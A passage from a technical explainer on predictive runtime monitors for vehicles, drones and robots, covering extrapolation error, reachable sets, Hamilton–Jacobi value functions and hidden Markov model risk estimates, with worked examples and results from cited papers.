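The first term is the cut-off error, the second comes from the velocity estimate and the third from the acceleration estimate. (In the paper's general formula, the second part lacks the factors s and s²/2. This is harmless up to one second ahead, where neither factor exceeds 1.)

The wall example shows the effect of the second term. The three readings fit a car that is braking at a constant 8 metres per second squared and now moving at 10.0 metres per second. The backward difference gives 10.4 because it averages the speed over the last tenth of a second, when the car was moving faster. With A = 8 and J = 0, the bound allows an error of 0.4s metres after s seconds, or 0.52 metres after 1.3 seconds. The true distance at that moment would be 3.76 metres, exactly 0.52 more than the forecast.

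The error grows with the horizon because each term contains a power of s. For example, suppose a car drives at 5 metres per second round a bend with a radius of 5 metres, and the monitor has its exact velocity and acceleration. Half a second ahead, a straight-line forecast is wrong by 0.62 metres and a second-order curve by 0.10 metres. One second ahead, the errors are 2.4 and 0.8 metres. The curve is still more accurate, but doubling the horizon multiplies its error by about eight, compared with about four for the straight line.

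Jerky motion makes the bound useless much sooner. A car that goes from coasting to braking at 8 metres per second squared within a tenth of a second has a jerk of 80 metres per second cubed. The first term alone then allows an error of 1.7 metres half a second ahead and 13 metres one second ahead. If a controller switches instantly between two commands, J is not finite and the bound does not apply.

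The bound is also hard to use as a guarantee because someone has to supply A and J. The monitor of a black-box system observes only past motion, and the controller may brake or steer more sharply in the next second than it ever has. The physical limits of the brakes and tyres restrict A, but they usually allow such a large J that the bound is too loose for deciding whether to warn.

### Small measurement errors

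The bound assumes exact readings. Suppose instead that the last distance in the wall example comes out 5 centimetres too short, at 9.95 metres. The estimated velocity changes by 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 metres per second, and the estimated acceleration by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 metres per second squared, from 8 to 3. The curve becomes

9.95 − 10.9s + 1.5s²

which reaches the wall after 1.07 seconds. If the reading is 5 centimetres too long, the estimated acceleration is 13 and the predicted closest distance is 6.28 metres. An error of half a percent in one reading therefore determines whether the monitor predicts a crash or a comfortable stop.

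In general, an error e in the last reading shifts a second-order forecast by

e × (1 + s/τ + s²/(2τ²))

and each further order adds another, steeper term. With ten readings a second, the multipliers are as follows.

| Forecast | 0.5 s ahead | 1 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 6 | 11 |
| Second-order curve | 18.5 | 61 |
| Third-order curve | 39 | 228 |

Reading the sensor more often makes the forecast more sensitive to sensor error if the monitor uses consecutive readings without smoothing. At a hundred readings a second, the multiplier for a second-order curve extrapolated one second ahead is about 5,100, so a one-millimetre error moves the forecast by about five metres. But a longer interval τ between readings makes the estimates of velocity and acceleration more out of date, as the bound shows, so the choice of τ is a compromise.

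A simpler forecast can be more accurate when the data are noisy. *LaWM* (2026) compares several simple predictors on 554 clips of real video, using an object's tracked position in six frames to predict its position in the next ten. Assuming constant velocity gave a mean error of 0.449, while assuming constant acceleration gave 0.744, which was worse than assuming that the object stayed still. The paper attributes this to acceleration estimates that amplify the tracking noise. A Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, hardly changed either figure.

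*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice for a drone that plans its way around moving obstacles. Its tracker estimates each obstacle's acceleration, which helps it follow a person who stops or turns. The prediction drops the acceleration and assumes constant velocity, because an error δa in the acceleration would shift the predicted position by ½·δa·t², while an error δv in the velocity shifts it by only δv·t. Assuming constant velocity would give a false alarm for the braking car, so whether to include acceleration depends on how good the sensor is and how far ahead the monitor has to look.

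Another remedy is to fit the curve to more readings than it strictly needs. *Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) added extrapolation to RTLola, a language for writing monitors. An engineer states in one line of code which quantity to predict, from how many readings, with what kind of curve and how far ahead. In the paper's experiment, the monitor fitted a straight line to the last five values. With five readings, an error in the last one shifts the estimated velocity only a fifth as much as it would with two. But the estimate reflects the velocity two readings ago, which is out of date if the drone is braking.

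They tested this on ten simulated drone flights with limits on altitude and flight area. The monitor predicted 94.7% of area violations a quarter of a second ahead, with false alarms in 0.7% of harmless cases. For altitude, the figures were 88% and 1.4%. Predictions further ahead were worse for both limits, especially altitude, but a quarter of a second gives a drone little time to stop.

### Results on racing cars

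In Henzinger and colleagues' simulations of racing cars, built on the F1Tenth platform for one-tenth-scale cars, the Taylor-based monitor's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the controller. The monitor gave false alarms in a much larger share of harmless steps for cars that steered towards the most open space than for cars that tracked a planned path. This held whether the monitor looked half a second or one second ahead.

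Doubling the horizon to one second raised that share about fivefold for the gap-following cars and sevenfold for the path-tracking cars. At that horizon, roughly half of all warnings were false even for the path-tracking cars.

A car that tracks a planned path turns smoothly, so a polynomial fits its motion well. A car that heads for the widest opening can change direction suddenly when another opening becomes wider, and the monitor then predicts that a brief swerve will continue as a long curve towards the wall.

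The Taylor-based monitor was significantly more accurate overall than time to collision, particularly in smooth turns, where a straight-line forecast takes the car off the track. For one of the two controller types, however, it raised more false alarms than time to collision, whose straight-line forecast leaves out momentary twitches as well as bends in the path.

The paper also reports results for an F-16 fighter aircraft, but the printed counts of missed and false alarms are inconsistent with the printed rates. These results cannot support a comparison until somebody corrects them. The car results do not have this problem, but they come from simulations with hand-written controllers. Results could be worse for a real car with a noisy sensor and a neural network controller.

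### Decisions that have not yet changed the motion

Suppose a car is driving parallel to a wall, one metre away, when its controller steers it towards the wall with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The car reaches the wall 0.63 seconds later. Until the swerve begins, its readings are identical to those of a car that will carry on straight, so no curve fitted to them can distinguish the two. After a tenth of a second, the car has moved sideways by 2.5 centimetres, which a sensor with errors of 5 centimetres can't reliably detect. After two tenths, it has moved 10 centimetres and the monitor can give a warning, but the car is then only about 0.4 seconds from hitting the wall.

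Extrapolation also causes false alarms. A car that always turns late drives straight at the wall before every corner, and a monitor with a long horizon warns each time because the motion observed so far gives no sign of the coming turn.

*A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (2014) puts the useful range of forecasts based only on physics at less than a second, because they cannot anticipate a manoeuvre, such as slowing down for a junction, or a reaction to a vehicle in front. Better sensors and faster computers have not removed this limit, since past motion does not contain the missing information.

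*Predictive Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Systems* outlines a monitor that uses a drone's past flight to estimate the commands behind it. *Multimodal Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Safety of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Aurandt, Jones and colleagues, describes one that predicts a few plausible manoeuvres, such as stopping, merging or turning, and checks the safety requirement against each. This monitor can be set to require that every predicted future be safe, or that the probability of safety be at least a chosen level, such as 95%.

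They tried this on an F1Tenth car with a predictor that simulates many possible movements and could run 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. It was less accurate than the best available predictors, which were neural networks trained on recorded traffic, but none of those could run even ten times a second on the same computer, and they needed a desktop graphics processor. With either kind of predictor, the monitor can warn only of manoeuvres that appear among its predicted futures, so it may miss the manoeuvre chosen by a controller that fails in a new way.

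## Computing every state the system could reach

Worst-case prediction covers every possible manoeuvre instead of a few likely ones. A program starts from the system's current state and the limits on speed, acceleration and disturbances such as wind. It computes the reachable set, meaning every state the system could reach, for each future moment and warns if any of those sets touches the unsafe region.

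### A pedestrian two metres from the lane

Suppose a person is standing 2 metres from the lane in which a car is approaching. Extrapolation predicts that the person will stay there and never enter the lane. A worst-case monitor assumes only that the person can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. After t seconds, the person must be inside a disc with a radius, in metres, of

r(t) = 2t

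The disc touches the lane after 1 second, and after 3 seconds its radius is 6 metres. If the car will have passed within a second, the monitor does not warn, which is correct whatever the person does. If the car will arrive in 3 seconds, the monitor warns.

Such a monitor is *sound*, meaning that it misses no violation as long as the assumed speed limit holds. It also gives needless alarms, because the disc includes a sudden dash into the road, however unlikely that is. The monitor therefore warns about everyone standing beside the road, although most people who stand there stay there.

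A limit on acceleration makes the disc smaller. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, assume that a pedestrian accelerates by at most 0.6 metres per second squared. Until the person reaches top speed, their position lies within

r(t) = ½ × 0.6 × t²

metres of the point they would reach at their present velocity. For the standing person, this radius is 2.7 metres after 3 seconds instead of 6, and the disc touches the lane only after 2.6 seconds. (The program also adds the width of the body and the possible sensor error.) In recordings of 400 walking people, the predicted sets always contained the person.

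Prediction was harder on public roads. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, ran a later version in a BMW on four 17-kilometre drives near Munich. They had raised the assumed limit on pedestrian acceleration to 1 metre per second squared, but measurements still exceeded it in 6.9% of 15,650 cases. Measured pedestrian speeds exceeded the assumed limit of 2 metres per second in 5.8%. Most violations of the program's assumptions came from noisy measurements or an incomplete map, but some road users did break them. A person who starts to run can leave the predicted set, and the monitor can then miss a collision.

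Looser limits prevent such misses but cause more alarms. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that an acceleration limit of 10 metres per second squared would mark almost every object as a collision risk. Over the paper's 5-second horizon, a vehicle with that limit could end up ½ × 10 × 5² = 125 metres from its expected position.

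### Traffic rules make the sets smaller

A monitor that used only physical limits would have to allow for every oncoming car swerving across the road. Koschi and Althoff therefore assume that vehicles keep to permitted lanes, exceed the speed limit by at most 20% and do not merge directly in front of the automated car. The aim is *legal safety*, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as the automated car never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

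When someone breaks a rule, the program stops assuming that person will follow it. In one of Koschi and colleagues' recordings, a pedestrian steps onto the road at 1.4 metres per second. The program first assumes that the person will stop as soon as possible. Half a second later the person has taken another step, and no position satisfies both the rule and the limits on human movement, so the program drops the rule and predicts that the person will cross.

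By then the car may have fewer options. In one simulation, a pedestrian had just entered a crossing, and a car travelling at 13.8 metres per second could avoid them only by swerving. At 12.5 metres per second, it could still have avoided them by braking.

Koschi and Althoff's program also places imaginary road users wherever something blocks the car's view. On the Munich drives, it predicted the motion of about 164,000 visible and 212,000 imaginary road users over 29,818 planning steps. Predicting all road users two seconds ahead took 9.9 milliseconds on average, and the computing time grew in proportion to the prediction horizon. The researchers then ran a planner on the recorded data, and it found a path clear of all the predicted sets in all but a few situations. In one of these, the program had no information about right of way, so it allowed for an oncoming car turning across the BMW's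 path.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated reachability checks in test drives. *SanDRA* (2025) applies them to driving decisions made by a large language model.

Another way to reduce needless alarms is to consider only what a road user seems likely to do. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) bases its sets on a vehicle's recent behaviour. In a simulation, 89% of 1,500 sets were correct, with accuracy falling from 100% one step ahead to 77% ten steps ahead. Most errors occurred when the vehicle changed manoeuvre, which is when a warning matters most. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) also obtains smaller sets by sorting recorded walks by type of behaviour, but a pedestrian who switches behaviour may leave them.

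### How a program stores and moves a set

A disc is enough for a pedestrian, but the state of a car or drone has several linked quantities. Many programs use a *zonotope*, which consists of a centre c and a list of arrows g₁, g₂ and so on. It contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with each β between −1 and 1

If the motion follows a linear law, the program moves all of the infinitely many states in the set at once by applying the law to the centre and to each arrow. It adds another arrow to allow for wind.

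Zonotopes also record how quantities depend on each other. For the earlier car that corrects half of its error at each step, the position is β and the correction is −½β, so the new position is ½β. The crude analysis in effect used a separate β for the correction, so the range of positions it computed grew instead of shrinking.

For curved motion, the program approximates each curved function with a polynomial, computes a bound on the error over the whole set, and enlarges the result by that bound. If the set at one step contains every reachable state, so does the set at the next, which keeps the result sound for any number of steps.

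The choice of polynomial can determine whether the result is useful. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares two polynomial approximations of the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. A Taylor polynomial of degree 10 fits well near the centre but badly at the edges, and its enclosure is 30 million times the true width. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree fits well across the whole interval, and its enclosure is 1.3 times the true width. The better fit also changed the verdict on some safety questions about simulated control loops from "unknown" to "proven".

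If the enclosure touches the unsafe region, the result is "unknown", which Cairoli and colleagues treat as unsafe. Looseness in the computation therefore causes needless alarms, in addition to those the assumptions already cause.

A program must also cover the moments between its time steps, because a car at 13.8 metres per second travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Koschi and colleagues compute one set for each interval, containing everywhere a pedestrian could be during it. A two-second prediction took 23 milliseconds per pedestrian with intervals of 0.1 seconds. Intervals of 0.5 seconds cut this to 5 milliseconds, but each set then had to cover half a second of possible movement.

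Computing only the part of the set that matters also saves time. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), computing the full reachable set of a vehicle with uncertain dynamics took 0.457 seconds, while finding how far the vehicle could move in one direction, such as towards the automated car, took 0.154 seconds. Computing the full set is faster when there are three or more directions to check.

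### When a neural network chooses the commands

The set shrinks further if the monitor considers only the commands the controller could issue. Computing these commands exactly is generally intractable for a neural network, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, so programs compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's output for all states in the current set and calculating how the set moves under the physics until the next command is due. For instance, if a car is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from a wall, the bounds might show that the network will steer 2 to 5 degrees away from it, so the program can ignore all other angles.

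Analysing a neural-network controller directly requires the network's weights. If the controller is a black box, the monitor can use the command it has just issued. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a one-tenth-scale racing car. A program computes where the command could take the car over a short period and switches to a safety controller if any of those positions touches an obstacle. The method works with any controller and avoids warning about every swerve the car could make. But it assumes that opposing cars keep their speed and direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent that suddenly turns.

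### Could any controller still prevent the violation?

A *viability monitor* warns only if no sequence of commands can be relied on to prevent a violation, whereas a worst-case monitor that has no information about the controller warns if at least one sequence could lead to a violation. A viability monitor needs a model of the machine and the limits of its commands, but no information about the learned controller.

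Yoon, Chou and colleagues, in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement*, built such a monitor for drones that must stay inside a *geofence*, the region where they have permission to fly. Suppose a drone is d metres from the fence and flies straight at it at v metres per second. If it can accelerate away from the fence by at most a, the best that any controller can achieve after T seconds is a distance of

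d − vT + ½aT²

The monitor doesn't have to search through possible commands, because accelerating away continuously is always best. Wind and model errors are random, so the monitor requires a reserve of M metres, large enough to cover them with a chosen probability. Alternatively, it can report the highest probability for which the drone still passes the test, which gives a measure of risk instead of a yes or no.

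With v = 8 m/s, a = 2 m/s² and no wind, a drone 20 metres from the fence can stop 4 metres before it. From 15 metres, the best distance after 4 seconds is −1 metre, which is past the fence, so the monitor warns. For T = 6 the formula gives +3 metres, because the drone could cross the fence and return in that time, and a monitor that checked only that moment would not warn. Yoon and colleagues therefore run up to 30 monitors side by side, each checking a different moment in the next 12 seconds.

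The researchers tested the monitors on a recorded drone flight in windy conditions, with 250 randomly placed imaginary fences. The monitors missed fewer than 1% of violations and gave false alarms in fewer than 0.3% of cases. They had based the acceleration limits on the recorded flight, so the monitors considered few commands that the autopilot would not have used. If the drone could brake much harder than its autopilot ever does, the monitors would warn later and miss more violations.

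The main drawback of a viability monitor is that it may give no warning about a bad controller. In the example, the drone needs 16 metres to stop. If its autopilot has failed and is not braking, the monitor gives no warning at 20 metres or at 17, because a better controller could still stop in time. It first warns when the distance falls below 16 metres, when it is too late to stop. Allowing one second to react would move the warning to 24 metres. Yoon and colleagues also suggest restricting the commands the monitor considers to those the actual controller uses, which requires some knowledge of that controller. A late warning can be an advantage if an automatic system responds at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft systems that avoid needless interventions by starting the last available manoeuvre just before it is too late.

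### The Hamilton–Jacobi value function

For a car that can only brake, a single number shows how close it is to losing its last safe option. If the margin is d, the speed v and the braking a, this number is

V = d − v²/(2a)

The small racing car from the first example needs 0.72 metres to stop. If it braked now, at a margin of 2.4 metres, its smallest margin would be V = 1.68 metres.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* extends the idea to machines that can steer and to worst-case disturbances. The *value function* V(τ, x) is the smallest margin over the next τ seconds if the machine starts in state x, the controller acts to maximise that margin, and the disturbance acts to minimise it. If V is positive, some controller can keep the machine safe for that long. The states with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the disturbance can force a violation. The states from which a controller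 can avoid failure indefinitely form the *viability kernel*, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes as the largest safe set.

A program usually computes V on a grid of states, working backwards in time. It starts with V = φ, the safety margin itself, and repeatedly applies

V_new(x) = min( φ(x), max over commands of min over disturbances of V_old(next state) )

For very small time steps, this rule becomes a partial differential equation. After the calculation, the monitor only has to look up V at the current state. The direction in which V rises most steeply also indicates the best command.

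This calculation used to take minutes to hours, so engineers did it in advance and could not update it when the wind or the obstacles changed. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes how to do it during operation on a graphics processor. A standard problem with three state variables, in which one aircraft evades another, takes 9 milliseconds. A small onboard computer solved it 66 times a second with 41 grid points per variable. A pursuit problem with four variables and 31 grid points per variable (about a million grid cells) takes 16 milliseconds.

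Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by 31. At the same speed per cell, five variables would take about half a second, six about 15 seconds and seven about 8 minutes. A detailed drone model with 13 variables would need more than 10¹⁹ cells.

### Learned value functions

*DeepReach* (2021) replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen points. This makes models with many variables practical, but it weakens the guarantee. According to *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network may classify an unsafe state as safe.

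ConDR trains the network to overestimate danger rather than underestimate it. The training target is slightly below the true value, and errors that make a state look safer than it is are penalised more heavily. Another part of the training discourages the network from classifying every state as unsafe. An exact solution of the modified problem would never exceed the true value and would be at most ετ below it, where ε is a margin the engineer chooses.

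Real networks only approximate that solution. In a six-variable version of the aircraft problem, DeepReach misclassified 1.2% of unsafe states as safe, and ConDR 0.06%. But ConDR misclassified 0.65% of safe states as unsafe, about twice DeepReach's share. Givens and colleagues then let each network take over from a simple controller whenever it predicted danger. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision.

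| System | Starting states | No monitor | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, simple pursuer | Confirmed safe | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, learned pursuer | Confirmed safe | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Drone, 13 variables | Not confirmed safe | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

No exact solution exists to show which of the drone's starting states were safe, so some of its collisions may have been unavoidable. The aircraft in the second row started from states where an exact solver had found that a controller could avoid a collision, so the 7.8% collision rate shows how far even the cautious network is from guaranteeing safety.

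Engineers can compensate for a trained network's errors by raising its alarm threshold. If the network violates the equation by at most δ everywhere, warning whenever V ≤ δT covers every unsafe state over a horizon of T. But nobody can check every state. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 points and obtained a δ that, with 99.9% confidence, holds for 99% of the sampled region. The remaining 1% can include states that a particular machine visits often, because uniform sampling doesn't account for how often the machine visits each state.

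## Estimating the probability of harm from a model of hidden states

A monitor can avoid many of the needless alarms that worst-case prediction raises by assigning a probability to each possible case and updating it with each sensor report, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

### An aircraft on approach

Severe runway incursions in the United States rose by 44% in 2025, although the total number of incursions fell slightly, as Ryan reports in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (2026). In the earlier runway example, an aircraft is approaching, and a single maintenance vehicle beside the runway is either stationary or moving towards it. The monitor has only the reports of an image recogniser, which is sometimes wrong.

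Before any report, the probability that the vehicle is moving is 0.1. The recogniser reports "moving" with probability 0.9 if the vehicle is moving and 0.2 if it is not. If the aircraft continues its landing, the probability of a collision is 0.6 if the vehicle is moving and 0.01 if it is stationary.

The recogniser now reports "moving". There are two ways this could have happened:

moving, and correctly reported: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

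stationary, and wrongly reported: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the vehicle is moving is the first number's share of the total:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 1/3

The monitor then averages the collision risk over both states:

1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21

With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the monitor does not warn yet. The report is probably wrong because stationary vehicles are much more common.

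Before the next report arrives, the vehicle may start or stop. Suppose each of these changes has a probability of 0.1. The probability that the vehicle is moving becomes

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.37

and the monitor applies Bayes' rule again. A second "moving" report raises the probability to 0.72 and the collision risk to 0.44, so the monitor warns. If the second report is "not moving", the risk falls to 0.05.

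This is a *hidden Markov model*. It consists of a list of states, the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability of each sensor report in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor's current probabilities for the states are its *belief*, and the general update is

new belief in s′ ∝ P(report | s′) × Σ over s of old belief in s × P(s → s′)

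where ∝ means that the monitor rescales the results to add up to 1. The estimated risk is the sum, over all states, of the belief in a state times the risk in that state.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Perhaps the airport has little data on its vehicles, and engineers can say only that the initial probability of movement lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The same "moving" report then gives a range of risks:

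| Initial probability of movement | Probability after the report | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

A cautious monitor uses the highest value, 0.32, and warns. A monitor that uses the single best guess of 0.1 does not.

An *interval hidden Markov model* replaces each initial and transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. Skurka and colleagues define its risk estimate as the highest risk that any ordinary hidden Markov model within the bounds would give for the reports received. If the true model is within the bounds, this estimate is never lower than the ideal monitor's.

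Wider intervals make the monitor more cautious and less informative. If the initial probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the monitor would revert to worst-case prediction. The cautious risk would be 0.6 regardless of the first report, because the vehicle might have been certain to move from the start.

Sometimes nobody can give even a rough probability for an event, such as whether a driver will obey an instruction to wait. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) models such cases with a *Markov decision process*, which has probabilities for some events and a set of possible choices for others. The monitor reports the highest risk over every way of making those choices.

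The obvious method is to keep a separate belief for every possible combination of choices, but the number of beliefs can grow exponentially. Junges, Torfah and Seshia construct models with 2n + 1 states for which a monitor needs 2^n beliefs. With 61 states, it needs about a billion.

Deleting small probabilities to save memory is unsafe. Suppose a monitor estimates a 1% chance that a second vehicle is present and rounds it down to zero. If the camera then sends a report that only a second vehicle could cause, none of the monitor's remaining states can account for it. Junges and colleagues show that the resulting error in the risk estimate has no upper limit.

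One method for calculating the risk of harm has a computing time that grows only polynomially. It makes one copy of the model for each report received and sends every path that contradicts a report back to the start. The highest probability of reaching harm in this enlarged model equals the risk given the reports.

In the largest airport model, with 41,820 states, tracking beliefs exceeded a one-second limit in all 50 test runs. The new method took 0.14 seconds on average after 100 reports. After 500 reports, it stayed within the limit in 11 of the 50 runs with an exact solver and in all 50 with a faster approximate one.

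Engineers can also do the calculation in advance. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) describes a car whose sensor can't distinguish an icy road from the ground beside it. After the reports "dry, icy, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 13/22, or about 0.59. For sequences of up to three reports and a warning threshold of 0.25, the rule "warn after two icy reports in a row" gives exactly the right warnings and needs no arithmetic during operation.

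Checking such a rule is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The program nevertheless produced rules that it proved correct for 10²² possible sequences of reports. The proofs assume that the hidden Markov model is exactly right.

### Learning the intervals

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs that record the true state. Engineers first list the states and the possible transitions, using knowledge such as Newtonian physics. The program then estimates how likely each transition is.

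Every interval starts almost as wide as possible, for example from 0.01 to 0.99. Each also has a *strength* n, which works like a number of earlier observations. If the simulated system visits a state N times and makes a particular transition k times, the new bounds are

lower = (n × old lower + k) / (n + N)

upper = (n × old upper + k) / (n + N)

and n grows by N. Take n = 10. If a stationary vehicle starts to move in 10 of 100 observations, the interval becomes 0.09 to 0.18. With 1 of 10, the observed frequency is the same but the interval is 0.06 to 0.55. (The program actually stores two strengths, and uses the lower one when new data contradict the interval, so that old data count for less.)

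Ordinary simulations mostly produce common situations, so the intervals for rare states stay wide. To narrow them, the program computes the lowest and highest risk for a set of test sequences. Where the two are far apart, it picks hidden states that could have produced the reports and starts new simulations from them. It stops when the average gap falls below a chosen threshold. This requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, so it can't be done with a real aircraft.

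Steering the simulations this way produced an equally good monitor after exploring about a third fewer states for a simplified model of two robots that must not collide. It made little difference for a small airport model.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the exact probabilities as the number of samples tends to infinity, provided the learned model has the same states as the true one. Their theorem gives no guarantee for a finite amount of data, and the true value can lie outside a learned interval.

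The intervals shrink faster than the data justify. Their width falls as 1/N, while the random error in an observed frequency falls only as 1/√N. In the example above, if the true probability is 0.1, 10,000 visits give an interval about 0.001 wide, but the observed frequency is typically wrong by about 0.003. The interval would therefore contain the true value only about one time in eight. The error is small for a state visited this often, but the monitor is no longer guaranteed to err on the side of caution.

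### Results on small and large models

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on models of an airport, two robots and the board game snakes and ladders. They had written the true models, so they could calculate the ideal monitor's risk estimate and compare the learned monitors' estimates with it.

On the models small enough to learn well, the interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with one exception described below. It gave only modestly more false alarms. Ordinary hidden Markov models, learned from the same number of samples but without intervals, were less safe. In one two-robot model, they underestimated the risk for almost half the test sequences, usually by a small amount.

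The underestimates can be large when a dangerous state is rare. Suppose a state leads to a crash with probability 0.3, but the simulated system has visited it only three times. The chance that none of those visits ended in a crash is 0.7³, or about one in three. In that case, the ordinary model would estimate the probability of a crash as zero, while the interval, again with n = 10, would run from 0.01 to 0.76. To test this, Skurka and colleagues built a model with many rarely visited states, and the ordinary monitor rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk.

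They also compared two predictors that learn the risk directly from the reports, without a model of the states. The table gives their measurements for a two-robot model with 2,161 states.

| Monitor | Training time | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval hidden Markov model | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s (on a graphics processor) | 1.6 ms |

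Regression was thousands of times faster than the interval model, but it produced overly smooth estimates and compromised safety. The neural network was much less accurate. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to its being designed for systems without random motion, so the result is weak evidence about neural predictors in general.

Twenty milliseconds is fast enough for many uses. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) allows 10 to 100 milliseconds for a prediction 3 to 5 seconds ahead. But larger models will take longer, and the method had worse problems with them. With an airport model of 10,760 states, none of the methods learned a reasonable monitor. The interval model's estimates still erred on the side of caution but were far from the ideal ones. With 21,520 states, learning did not finish within 12 hours unless the researchers left out some variables.

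Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare in the large models. Real airports have far more possible situations than either model, and violations there are rarer still.

### Inferring how a drone is turning

The hidden state can also be a command. An observer can measure a drone's position and velocity, but not the turn rate its autopilot has commanded. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan) assigns a probability to each of several possible turn rates. After each measurement, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the turn rates that fit the new position.

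For each turn rate, the monitor then looks up a reachable set, which allows for wind and for gradual changes in the turn. The researchers had computed these sets in advance, in 5,600 calculations for each horizon. The monitor adds up the probabilities of all turn rates whose set touches an obstacle:

P(collision) ≤ Σ of p(turn rate), over turn rates whose reachable set touches the obstacle

The sum is an upper bound because a set can touch the obstacle even if the drone is unlikely to hit it. The monitor warns when the sum exceeds 0.95.

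Chou and colleagues replayed recorded drone flights over the grasslands of eastern Colorado, with a position every 0.4 seconds. They placed imaginary obstacles five metres wide on or near the flight path. The monitor missed no collisions at any horizon. The table shows how often it warned about an obstacle that the drone did not hit.

| Distance of obstacle from the flight path | 2 s ahead (straight / turning) | 4 s ahead (straight / turning) | 6 s ahead (straight / turning) |
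|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0% / 0% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| 20 m | 0% / 0% | 34% / 58% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 m | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 99% |
| 100 m | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% |

A forecast six seconds ahead is therefore usable in open country but not between buildings. Each prediction took about a tenth of a second.

Simulating random flights instead of computing sets gave almost no false alarms, but on straight flights it missed 31% of collisions when predicting two seconds ahead and 97% when predicting six seconds ahead. Chou and colleagues explain that random samples can miss an obstacle. The threshold must also have contributed, because even an ideal forecaster could rarely be 95% sure that a drone will hit a five-metre square six seconds later. A lower threshold would have suited the simulations better.

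Many of the 200 test segments must overlap, because each lasts about 14 seconds and the paper reports only 800 seconds of flight, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate segments would. (Sankaranarayanan's slides in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems* give 45 minutes, almost enough for separate segments.) *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) also points out that the guarantee covers the reachable sets but not the estimated probabilities of the turn rates.

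### Inferring where a robot is going

*Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) treats a robot's goal as the hidden state. If a monitor has a map, knowing the goal may help it predict that the robot will turn at the next door, even when the robot's past motion gives no sign of the turn.

Their monitor divides the map into cells and lists possible goals, such as "reach the loading bay while avoiding the workshop". With five marked regions, each of which the robot may want to visit or avoid, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The monitor assumes that the robot usually, but not always, takes an efficient route:

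P(next cell | goal) ∝ exp(−β × (cost of the step + cheapest remaining route to the goal))

A larger β means a more consistently efficient robot. At β = 0, it moves at random.

Suppose a robot's goal is either A or B, with equal probability, and it comes to a junction. Going left makes the total route to A two units shorter than going right, and the route to B two units longer. With β = 1, a robot heading for A goes left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, and a robot heading for B goes left with probability 0.12. If the robot goes left, the probability that its goal is A rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

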